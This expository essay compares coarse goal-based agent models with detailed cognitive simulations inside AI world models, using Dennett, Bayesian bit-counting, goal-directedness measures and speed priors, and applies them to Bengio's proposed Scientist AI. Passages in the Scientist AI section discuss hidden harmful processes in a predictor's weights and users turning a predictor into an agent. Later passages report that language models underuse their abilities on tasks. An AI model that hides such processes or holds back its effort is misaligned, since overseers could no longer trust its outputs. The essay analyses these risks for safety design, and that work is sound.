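# Coarse and detailed models of agents inside AI world models

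## What are the two ways to model an agent inside a world model?

A world model is a system's learned representation of how the world works, which the system uses to predict and explain what it observes. Much of what an AI system observes comes from people writing text, making purchases and driving cars. To explain such data, a world model needs hypotheses about agents, which are things that choose their actions based on what they want and believe. These hypotheses can take two forms. A coarse agent model describes an agent by a goal, some beliefs and a simple rule for how rationally the agent acts. A cognitive simulation reproduces the steps of the agent's thinking, down to some stated level of detail.

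Suppose we want to predict whether a commuter will take an umbrella when the forecast gives a 40% chance of rain. The coarse model includes three things: she wants to stay dry but would rather not carry things, she has seen the forecast, and she mostly picks the option that suits her better. Getting soaked is much worse for her than carrying an umbrella all day, so she probably takes it.

A simulation of the same decision starts earlier, with what she sees. She glances at her phone while hunting for her keys, and may or may not register the forecast. The grey sky outside the window reminds her of last Tuesday, when she got wet, and then of the umbrella she left on a train in March. She weighs the two memories, and her decision also depends on whether she can see the umbrella by the door. The simulation also produces a probability that she takes the umbrella, which may well be the same as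 the coarse model's, but it needs far more information and computing to do so. Unlike the coarse model, it includes the umbrella's location, so its prediction changes if someone moves the umbrella into a cupboard.

These are the ends of a range. Models of what the economist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality fall in between, with an agent that pursues a goal with limited knowledge, time and attention. A modeller can start from the coarse description and add limits one at a time. For example, the commuter might check the forecast on only four mornings in five, think about the walk to the station but not the walk home, and settle for the first option that seems good enough. Each addition makes the model longer and a little more like a simulation. Simulations also vary in detail, from those that include only thoughts the commuter could put into words to those that model her neurons.

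A device model, by contrast, maps inputs directly to outputs. One such rule is that she takes an umbrella if the forecast chance of rain is 30% or more, and otherwise doesn't. A device model can be as short as that rule or as long as a table with an entry for every situation, but it doesn't describe what she wants or how she thinks. On ordinary mornings the rule may predict her behavior as well as any other model. But suppose rain is forecast and a friend offers to drive her from door to door. The coarse model immediately predicts that she will leave the umbrella behind, because it no longer serves her goal, while the rule still predicts that she will carry it.

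### Dennett's stances and the Martians

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of what goal-based descriptions are and when they are legitimate. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we predict its behavior from its material make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. This should always work in principle, but it is often hopeless in practice. Dennett's earlier *Intentional Systems* (1971) gives the example of a computer, which has too many physical variables to calculate with.

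Someone taking the design stance ignores what a thing is made of and assumes it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock were filled with liquid helium, though, one would have to go back to physics to predict what it would do. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

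That last procedure yields a coarse agent model, and Dennett's rules make the model easy to fill in. The modeller credits the agent with the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. The commuter looked at her phone, so the modeller can infer that she knows the forecast without inspecting her brain. The modeller also starts by assuming the agent is perfectly rational, then revises downward as the circumstances require. A cognitive simulation is closer to the design stance, since it predicts behaviour from how the agent's thinking is organised.

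The intentional stance can be applied to anything, but it is useful only when it improves prediction. With people and chess computers, it yields predictions that are not practically available any other way. A lectern also behaves exactly like an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett argued that this description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. A statistical learner applies roughly the same test, keeping a description if it improves prediction.

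Dennett took a harder objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Sufficiently intelligent Martians could predict people from physics alone, as engineers can predict a thermostat. By tracking particles, they could foresee the closing Dow Jones average days ahead without ever thinking of anybody as wanting anything. The objection is that beliefs and desires may then be just an aid for less intelligent minds. Dennett disagreed. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of the dialling finger and every vibration of the vocal cords. But countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who do not see this have missed a real pattern, which they could pick out only by describing people in terms of beliefs and desires.

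Dennett then set a Martian against an Earthling in a prediction contest. Both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone with her husband, who will be home within the hour with the boss. She asks him to bring a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will pull up and two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating the whole journey, including the braking that avoids a collision at an intersection. The Earthling's success would look like magic to a Martian with no notion of goals.

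The Martians' predictions are as accurate as anyone's and much more detailed, but the Martians don't know which details make no difference to the outcome. A system with limited computing power needs that knowledge, though an observer with unlimited computing power can do without it if the only task is to predict. Dennett also acknowledged limits to the intentional stance. It can't predict a trader's exact purchases or a politician's exact words. In chess, it usually narrows the legal moves to perhaps half a dozen serious ones without identifying the one a player will make. When people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, it gives no stable answer about what they believe.

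### Putting a number on "mostly rational"

Before a world model can use an entry like "she mostly picks the better option", it needs a planner, meaning a rule, rational or not, that turns an agent's goal into behaviour. A very common choice is the noisy-rationality formula, which economists know as the logit rule and AI researchers as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here P(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is how good that action is, judged by the agent's own goal and beliefs. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the agent gets closer to always choosing the best action.

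Suppose the commuter loses 1 unit of utility by carrying the umbrella and 5 by getting soaked. At a 40% chance of rain, Q is −1 for taking it and −0.4 × 5 = −2 for leaving it, so taking it is better by 1. She takes it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, if β = 1, and with probability 0.95 if β = 3. If the forecast drops to 10%, Q for leaving it rises to −0.5, and the probability that she takes it falls to 0.38 for β = 1 and 0.18 for β = 3. The forecast changes her belief but not her goal or her rationality, so the same utilities and β can be used for any forecast.

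The formula assumes that an agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. A commuter who forgets her umbrella whenever she is in a hurry violates this assumption, because she forgets it just as often on days when a downpour is certain. A model with a variable for attention could capture that. The formula also takes the Q values as given. Computing them takes one line of arithmetic for the umbrella decision but requires search for a chess position.

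### Scoring theories in bits

A theory, in the sense used here, is one hypothesis within a world model that assigns probabilities to observations. "She is noisily rational with β = 1" is a theory, and so is a full simulation of her morning. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a theory T once the data D are in:

P(T | D) = P(T) × P(D | T) / P(D)

P(T) is the prior, the theory's probability before the data. P(D | T) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the theory is true. The result is the posterior. Since P(D) is the same for every theory, comparing theories requires only the product of prior and likelihood.

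It is easier to add than to multiply, so people usually take logarithms. The log loss of a prediction is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. A coin-flip prediction always loses 1 bit, a confident correct one loses nearly nothing, and a confident wrong one loses a lot. Say the commuter takes her umbrella on eight out of ten mornings with a 40% forecast:

| β | Probability she takes it | Loss on a morning she takes it | Loss on a morning she leaves it | Total over ten mornings |
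|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.45 bits | 1.89 bits | 7.4 bits |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.07 bits | 4.40 bits | 9.4 bits |

The theory with β = 3 does better on each of the eight mornings but worse overall because of the other two. Each bit of difference is a factor of two in likelihood, so if β = 1 and β = 3 were equally probable at the start, β = 1 is now almost four times as probable.

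The prior can go into the same currency. A theory's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down in some chosen language, and a simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit. Under that prior the score of a theory is a plain sum:

total bits = description length + log loss on the data

The theory with the smallest total of length and log loss has the highest posterior probability. A theory that is ten bits longer than its rival starts out 2¹⁰ = 1024 times less probable. It becomes equally probable once its log loss is ten bits lower than the rival's, for instance after predicting a hundred mornings a tenth of a bit better each. A cognitive simulation is much more than ten bits longer than a goal and a value of β, so it has to predict each morning better, or predict over a longer period or for more people, before it becomes the more probable theory.

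### The Scientist AI

This question matters in practice because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals. Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, as Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported. LawZero is still building it. In July 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale, according to LawZero (2026).

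*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. A world model generates theories as causal statements, in natural or formal language, and weights them by their posterior under a simplicity prior. An inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X, averaged over all the theories by weight. For example, if the only theories are β = 1 and β = 3, the ten mornings above give them weights of about 0.79 and 0.21, and the probability that the commuter takes her umbrella at the next 40% forecast is 0.78. The system never has to pick one theory, so a coarse model and a simulation of the same person can both contribute to an answer.

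Nobody can compute that average over every possible theory. The 2025 design therefore uses amortised prediction, in which a neural network trains on examples generated from the theories and then answers each question without redoing the computation. The amount of computation a theory requires also affects how well it does, separately from its length. Bengio and colleagues left open which language the theories should use. That choice matters a good deal for agents, because describing a goal takes few words in a language that has a word for wanting and very many in one that has words only for particles.

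*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed version with new names for the parts. The Predictor outputs probabilities and is trained to approximate the posterior. It can answer a question directly, or it can average over unobserved statements that a second component, the Explainer, proposes as relevant. The Predictor, not the Explainer, estimates how likely each proposed statement is to be true. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls the Predictor the estimator and the Explainer the generator.

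The training data also change, through a process called contextualisation that sorts every record into one of two types. Direct measurements, outputs of executed code and proven results count as facts. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a sentence predicting a rise of at least 1.5°C in average temperatures by 2035, which enters the data only as a claim someone made. Whether the claim is true becomes an unobserved variable, which the Explainer must include whenever a record asserts the claim. So far, Bengio and colleagues have specified what contextualisation must achieve but have not provided a finished algorithm.

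As a result, agents appear nearly everywhere. Most ordinary text becomes a record of somebody saying something, and the sentence being true is only one possible cause of their writing it. The author may have been mistaken, lying or trying to sell something. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues already listed the author's intentions among the causes that the system should discover for itself. A Predictor that models authors wrongly will also get the facts wrong, because how far it should trust a statement depends on what the author knows and wants. The design doesn't specify how detailed the model of the author should be, so that depends on the prior, the data and whatever the Explainer proposes.

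### Predicting agents and being one

The proposal relies on a distinction between predicting an agent and being one. Bengio and colleagues argue that an honest Predictor can forecast planning and deception, and even the effects of its own published answers, without choosing any answer for the sake of its effects. They say a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers. One trained only to match its observations has no preference, while one that artificially puts double weight on a single class does. By this standard, giving a 90% probability to a burglar using the back window does not mean that a system prefers that outcome.

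With a coarse model, the distinction is easy to keep clear. The theory describes the burglar in a few statements: he wants valuables, believes the house is empty and is fairly careful. In a cognitive simulation, the machine works through the burglar's deliberation, listing the entrances, comparing their risks and choosing one. The goal is still the burglar's, but the planning now happens inside the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior may contain models of malicious agents without being malicious, because updating on data gives it no objective over its own outputs. That seems right about the posterior, which is a mathematical object and does not run. They place the remaining worry in the trained network, which does run and could have a harmful process hidden in its weights. They treat such a process as a departure from the posterior that training penalises. Much of the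 safety argument depends on whether this answer works as well for a running simulation as for a coarse model.

Misuse is a more immediate reason to care about detail. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and then doing it. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore suggest that a public version should refuse questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to synthesise LSD. A coarse model would predict that the chemist would choose an efficient route, which doesn't help the user unless the system also works out the route. An accurate simulation of the chemist's reasoning, however, would include the recipe.

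## When does the evidence favour a goal-based description?

On ordinary mornings, the commuter's 30% rule and her wish to stay dry predict the same behaviour. Dennett advised talking about wishes only where that improves prediction. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this advice into a method that calculates, from a record of behaviour, the probability that an agent produced it.

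The observer in their set-up sees a system's inputs and outputs but not its internals, and can explain the system as either a device or an agent. A device is a function that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next output. An agent has a goal and a planner, which picks a best action for that goal with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the remaining actions at random. This planner is cruder than the logit rule because it makes disastrous mistakes as often as trivial ones.

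The observer doesn't know in advance which device or which goal to try, so Orseau and colleagues average over all of them. Each device d has a prior weight w_d, each goal u has a prior weight w_u, and the two averages are called mixtures:

M_device = Σ w_d P(record | d)

M_agent = Σ w_u P(record | u)

Each mixture starts with a probability of one half. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

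P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

### Agents against devices in a gridworld

To test this, Orseau and colleagues steered a triangle around small mazes containing four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the kind of cell in front of it (six kinds) and its last move (four directions). That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so a deterministic rule takes 48 bits to write down. An agent's goal could be any one of the four balloons, which takes two bits to specify.

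Both mixtures are flexible, but they incur log loss while they learn. In a new situation, the device mixture assigns equal probability to all four moves, so its loss on the first move is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. (A nat is the unit of log loss under natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) If the triangle makes the same move each time that situation recurs, the loss on the tenth move is only 0.26 nats. The agent mixture loses at most 1.39 nats learning which balloon the triangle is after. Over T flawless moves, it loses another ln(T + 1) nats learning that ε is small, plus 0.69 nats for each move at which two directions were equally good. For twenty flawless moves without such ties, the total loss is at most about 4.4 nats.

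These are the losses for six of the trajectories, in nats, where lower is better:

| What the triangle did | Device mixture | Agent mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Headed for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 |
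| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The exponential of the gap gives the posterior odds. On the straight run to the magenta balloon, the agent mixture leads by 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85 nats, so the odds of an agent are e^6.85, or about 944 to 1, and the probability is 0.999. The detour to the blue balloon also favours an agent, by 11.49 nats, even though the triangle took almost twice as many steps as it needed, because the balloon was hard enough to reach that a device would rarely have got there.

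The random walk shows a weakness of the method. Guessing each move with probability one quarter would have given a log loss of 138.6 nats, and both mixtures did worse than that. The posterior probability of a device is still 92%, because it only compares the two families and does not reflect that neither explains the moves.

On the trajectory where the target changes, the goal-based description did better only because Orseau and colleagues used a slightly more detailed agent model, which can change its goal with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. With a single fixed goal, the agent model's loss on the same moves is 92.14 nats, and the device model would have won by almost 28 nats.

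The agent mixture did not include the goal of avoiding walls, although Orseau and colleagues note that it is tempting to attribute that goal to the wall-follower. The mixture's 25-nat loss is therefore evidence against the four balloon goals, but little evidence against goal-based descriptions in general. The obvious remedy is to include more goals, perhaps all of them.

### Every deterministic behaviour has a goal that fits

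If the observer may propose any goal at all, a good fit to the behaviour stops being informative. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) attributes to a system both a goal and an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in. The system aims to maximise the probability of succeeding at least once. The paper proves that a behaviour is deterministic exactly when it is the uniquely best behaviour for some such pair of goal and environment.

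*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that a behaviour is uniquely best in some environment exactly when it is deterministic. For any deterministic behaviour, there is an environment that gives a system a three-quarters chance of success at every step until it deviates from that behaviour, and no chance afterwards. A system that never deviates is certain to succeed eventually. Any other system has some chance of deviating before its first success, so it does worse. Conversely, a random behaviour is an average of other behaviours, and its success rate is the average of theirs. At least one of them must do as well, so the random behaviour can't be uniquely best.

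This construction describes the triangle that runs in circles as a perfectly rational agent that believes one step off the circle would ruin everything forever. The description predicts every move with certainty, so it loses no nats. As with Dennett's lectern, the beliefs are chosen to fit the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and cite *Agents and Devices* as the sort of test it challenges. They also concede that their framework can't determine which attributions are better, though they suspect that such contrived beliefs will rarely provide useful explanations.

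The theorem has an exception when the agent's abilities are limited. Suppose a driver with no memory is on a motorway with endless identical exits and wants to leave at the second one. If the driver continues with probability p at every exit, the chance of success is p(1 − p). This is highest at p = ½, so tossing a coin at each exit is the only optimal strategy for a driver without memory. A goal can therefore determine random behaviour too, provided the modeller also states what the agent cannot do.

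Fit can't rule out contrived goals, so we have to use description length instead. Writing down the circling triangle's goal requires writing down its whole behaviour and adding that any deviation is fatal. In the gridworld, that takes slightly more than 48 bits, compared with 48 bits for the plain rule and two bits for "reach the magenta balloon". The essay *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* makes the general point that a goal-based description never needs to be more than a constant longer than the behavioural one, but may be much shorter.

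A similar bound holds in the other direction. Orseau and colleagues point out that a programming language for devices can also express an interpreter for agents, so describing an agent as a device lengthens the description by at most the length of the interpreter. (A penalty for computing time greatly weakens this bound.) If the hypotheses include every computable device and every computable agent, the posterior odds between the labels "agent" and "device" therefore stay within fixed limits however much data comes in. Whether the shortest theory that fits well explicitly includes a goal matters more than which label it has.

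Orseau and colleagues give three examples. Newton's laws directly explain why a stone falls along a parabola, whereas saying that it "wants" to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally long. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is at the other extreme. It can play well without searching ahead, and a mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. The Scientist AI would face the same choice, and Bengio and colleagues expect it to use the parameters of a trained predictor as a theory only as a last resort, because such a theory would be so long.

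A goal-based description helps when a system's destination is easier to predict than its route. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, imagine a scientist who has no notion of goals. She studies a blob on the floor below two chutes, and a ball that rolls down a rugged slope and drops out of one of them. In over 90% of trials the blob ends up under the correct chute within five seconds, and it never exceeds a certain speed. From this she can reason backwards to roughly where the blob must be after three seconds, without knowing how it moves. This is also why the Earthling in Dennett's contest did so well with Mrs Gardner's bottle of wine. A goal-based description doesn't help with the stone, because its route is as predictable as its destination.

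### Measuring how much a goal helps

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, left devices out and compared a goal with random guessing. Their measure is called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It predicts behaviour from a given goal using the logit rule, adapted to sequences of decisions, and picks whichever β predicts best. The score is the improvement over a uniform guess, added up over all decisions:

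MEG = max over β of E[ Σ (log P_β(action) − log(1 / number of actions)) ]

The name comes from the fact that the logit rule is the most random way of behaving that achieves a given level of success. It therefore assumes nothing about the agent beyond the goal and how well the agent does at it. Suppose a mouse turns towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β has a log loss of 0.50 nats per choice and guessing has a log loss of 0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and so does one that always avoids it, because β can be negative.

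A high score can't show that a goal is the better explanation, because the comparison doesn't include a device. The thermostat, for example, would score well. The score does measure how many nats a goal saves, which is the first half of the calculation a world model needs. The second half is to subtract the length of the goal and check whether some rule does better.

MacDermott and colleagues also encountered the problem of contrived goals. Any deterministic behaviour gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions. They therefore restrict what a goal may refer to, for instance to places in a maze but not to moves. As an alternative, they mention a penalty on complex goals, and a simplicity prior is one such penalty.

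One of their experiments shows that several goals can fit the same behaviour, and that the one that fits best needn't be the one the designers put in. In a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge, they enlarged the target area from one square to four and, at each size, scored a policy that was optimal for that target. The score for the true goal fell as the target grew, because more behaviours would succeed by accident. When they let a neural network search for the best goal, the score stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest target squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted it better than the true one.

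Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each measures how well a formal model fits a system, and the result depends on the model chosen. They ask, for example, how to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it in under a certain number of minutes. This is less of a problem for a world model than for a philosopher, because the posterior depends only on how well a theory fits and how long it is. The prior partly resolves the tennis example, since the goal with the time limit takes longer to describe and is therefore less probable unless it better predicts what the player does, such as taking risky shots late in a slow match.

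Another of their objections is harder to answer. If there are two mice in the maze and each chooses based on what it expects the other to do, a model of one has to contain a model of the other. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. People anticipate each other all the time, so a goal that takes one line to write down may still take a great deal of computation to use.

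Later work has moved to language models. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested only small gridworlds, and attempts more complex environments. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates willingness from ability by estimating what a model can do on the component skills of a task, then checking how fully it uses those skills on the task itself. Most of the models it tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed. In the terms used here, a goal and a list of abilities are not enough to describe a model that performs worse than it could.

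In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, walk through mazes written out as text. One maze contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. GPT-OSS-20B reached its goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal. Yet it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. A coarse model with a goal and a small error rate would be nearly right, but it would treat those errors as random. Adding "keys attract it" makes the description a few bits longer and improves prediction in any maze with a key.

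Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the network's internal activations and recovered a rough map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the model and its goal, as well as plans several moves long. They argue that behaviour alone is not enough to characterise how an agent pursues a goal. A Bayesian would treat the activations as more data, and because a goal alone doesn't predict them, they favour a more detailed model. World models rarely have comparable data about people, so a simulation of the commuter can justify its length only by better predicting what she does and writes.

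### A coarse model against a simulation

Orseau and colleagues compared agents with devices, but the same arithmetic works for a coarse agent model against a cognitive simulation. The numbers in what follows are purely illustrative. Say a coarse model of a person takes 200 bits to write down and loses 1.2 bits per action, while a simulation takes 1,000,000 bits and loses 0.7. That is a generous advantage for the simulation. It corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a typical probability of about 62%, where the coarse model gives it 44%. After N actions the totals are equal when

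200 + 1.2N = 1,000,000 + 0.7N

which gives N = 999,800 / 0.5 = 1,999,600, or about 2 million actions.

| Observed actions | Coarse model, total bits | Simulation, total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,000,700 |
| 100,000 | 120,200 | 1,070,000 |
| 1,999,600 | 2,399,720 | 2,399,720 |
| 10,000,000 | 12,000,200 | 8,000,000 |

At the break-even point, the posterior switches quickly from the goal-based description to the simulation. Twenty actions later, the simulation is ahead by 10 bits on average, which makes it about a thousand times more probable. Chance variation in individual actions could easily move the break-even point by a few thousand actions either way, but that is a small shift on this scale.

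The time needed to record 2 million actions depends on what counts as an action. If the only data are the commuter's umbrella decisions on 250 working mornings a year, it would take 8,000 years. If every word she writes counts as an action, and she writes a thousand a day, it would take five and a half years. Few people leave a record like that in data available to a world model.

But a world model doesn't have to learn about each person from scratch. Much of what a simulation contains is the same for everyone, such as how memories fade or how attention moves from one thing to another. Suppose 980,000 of the million bits describe this shared machinery and 20,000 describe one person's particular memories and habits. Suppose also that the shared part, combined with the 200-bit coarse description of each person, already brings the loss down from 1.2 to 0.75 bits per action, and that the personal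 detail brings it down to 0.7. Here are the totals for a corpus of 10,000 people with 1,000 recorded actions each, in millions of bits:

| Theory of the whole corpus | Description | Loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bits per person, no shared machinery | 2.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| Shared machinery, 200 bits per person | 3.0 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Shared machinery, 20,000 bits per person | 201.0 | 7.0 | 208.0 |

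The evidence clearly favours the middle theory. The shared machinery appears in the description only once, however many people the corpus contains, and it saves more bits than it adds after about 2,200 people. The design of the Scientist AI should encourage this sharing, since Bengio and colleagues expect the prior to favour a world model built from many small, specialised mechanisms. Personal detail has to save more bits than it adds separately for each person. It adds 19,800 bits and saves 50 for every thousand actions, so it shortens the total description only for someone with more than 396,000 recorded actions.

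The size of the corpus matters more here than my invented savings would suggest if one took them literally.

If the shared machinery saved a millionth of a bit per word, it would save a million bits over a corpus of a trillion words, enough to offset its own length. With that much data, description length would rarely be a reason to leave a true and general fact about human thinking out of a world model, though the computing time needed to use the fact still might be.

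A model can also add personal details one at a time, rather than in blocks of 20,000 bits, starting with the shortest and most useful. The commuter's habit of forgetting her umbrella when she's in a hurry might take only 30 bits to describe, and including it could save at least that many bits in predicting her behaviour over a few hundred mornings. Until there is enough data to tell which details are right, many detailed versions of the commuter remain about equally probable, and their average predicts little better than the short description does.

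AI systems differ from people in this respect because all copies of a deployed language model share the same weights, so records of any copy are evidence for a single description. A world model could learn a quirk specific to one model, such as GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to keys, from every conversation and maze in which that model appears.

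## Do simplicity and speed priors favour coarse or detailed agents?

The discussion so far has considered only the bits needed to write down a simulation of the commuter and ignored the time needed to run it. A short program can sometimes produce a very detailed brain, in which case the detail adds few bits. A real computer also needs time for every step that a theory requires. Whether a prior favours coarse or detailed agents depends on whether it penalises program length, running time, or both.

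### Priors on length and on time

Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known simplicity prior in 1964. Imagine feeding a universal computer, one that can run any program, with random bits from a fair coin. A particular program p that is |p| bits long comes up with probability 2^−|p|. Solomonoff's prior for some data x is the probability that the computer's output starts with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over all programs p whose output starts with x

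Each program must reproduce the data exactly. If a theory is probabilistic, the program contains the theory plus a record of the random outcomes, which takes about as many bits as the theory's log loss. So |p| is the same total of description length and log loss as before. M ignores running time, so a program that finishes in a second gets the same weight as an equally long one that runs for a billion years. Nobody can compute M, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever print x.

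Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, adds the time:

Kt(x) = the minimum over programs p of |p| + log₂ t(p, x)

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x, so doubling the running time increases |p| + log₂ t by as much as adding one bit to the program. The logarithm makes Kt account for the time it takes to find the program as well as to run it. If we don't know which program prints x, we can run all of them side by side and give each a share of the time proportional to 2^−|p|. A program that needs t steps then finishes after about 2^|p| × t steps in total, and the logarithm of that number is |p| + log₂ t.

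Jürgen Schmidhuber built the speed prior on this idea in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. In *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003), he justified it by assuming that a machine with limited resources computes everything we observe. He postulated that the total prior probability of all data that no program can compute within t steps is at most inversely proportional to t.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that Schmidhuber's prior equals, up to a constant factor, the sum of 2^−2|p| / t(p, x). It counts the length of a program twice. They proposed a variant that counts it once:

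S(x) = Σ 2^−|p| / t(p, x)

They proved that the variant predicts nearly as well as Solomonoff's prior whenever a polynomial-time program (one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data) can estimate the true probabilities. If the data are also deterministic, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of the data's length. For Schmidhuber's original they could prove this only in the deterministic case, and they suspect that it predicts random data less well. People's behaviour looks at least partly random to any observer, so the variant is the better choice here, and "the speed prior" refers to it from now on.

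A speed prior is slow to compute. Filan and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time program can approximate their speed prior. If one could, another fast program could use it to print whichever bit had the lower predicted probability at each step. The prior would then mispredict every bit of a sequence that a fast program generates, which contradicts the guarantee that it makes few errors on such sequences.

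A cruder alternative is a hard limit, which excludes every program that needs more than a set number of steps and ignores running time among the rest. Vladimir Vovk published such a method in 1989, with a limit that can grow with the length of the data. Filan and colleagues point out that the user has to choose the limit in advance, and that the method can fail on anything that takes longer to compute. Its advantage is that it runs in polynomial time.

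### Can a short program produce a whole brain?

Coarse models have an initial advantage under a simplicity prior because a goal takes far fewer bits to specify than a list of the commuter's memories. But the list might be unnecessary, because her memories result from physical processes and the laws of physics are short. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimated that a program simulating the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits), and guessed that the shortest version might be a tenth as long. Given the right initial conditions, such a program would in principle produce every brain that has ever existed, without a list of anyone's memories. By contrast, simulating one person took a million bits in the earlier example.

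The program also needs an address that locates the commuter in its output. Hutter counted roughly 3 × 10^22 stars that have ever existed, so picking out the Sun takes 75 bits. Choosing among eight planets takes 3 bits, and choosing among seven billion people takes 33. For a corpus of 10,000 people, the laws, the planet and all the personal addresses come to about 490,000 bits, compared with 2 million bits for coarse models of the same people at 200 bits each.

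Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, argued that the universe's initial conditions may need hardly any bits to describe. The early universe may have been so uniform that a short formula describes it completely. Gravity and other chaotic processes would then have amplified tiny quantum fluctuations into galaxies, planets and animals, much as a one-line formula generates the endless detail of the Mandelbrot set.

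But, as Tegmark acknowledged, the short description covers every branch of the quantum state at once, including branches in which the Earth formed a metre further north, and singling out one branch takes an enormous amount of information. In his example, an experimenter measures the spins of n silver atoms. One line describes the set of all possible results, but writing down the results she actually gets takes n bits. *Law without law* (2017) likewise concludes that observations within a typical branch look very complex even if the whole is simple. Ćirković argues in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* that only the information that appears within a branch is physically relevant. That is certainly the information a world model has to predict, since all its data come from one branch.

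Hutter's 33 bits are therefore enough to pick the commuter from a list of people only after something else has specified the branch in which that list exists. At each conception, one sperm out of perhaps a hundred million reaches the egg, and specifying which one takes about 27 bits. If quantum chance decides each case, then by a rough calculation, specifying the commuter and ten generations of her ancestors this way takes over 50,000 bits for 2,047 conceptions. This total excludes information about what she has learned since her conception.

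Hutter also describes an extreme case, in which a tiny program writes the binary numbers one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). The resulting string contains every finite sequence of bits, including a complete transcript of the commuter's life, but the address where the transcript begins takes about as many bits to state as the transcript itself.

A theory can instead average over all the branches, so that the probability of a sentence is the total probability of the branches in which she writes it. Uncertainty about the branch then adds bits only through log loss on the data, and facts about her great-grandparents that leave no trace in the data add none. If the physics is right, no other theory has a lower expected log loss than this average. A coarse model could do better overall only by being shorter, and it isn't shorter when the corpus contains enough people.

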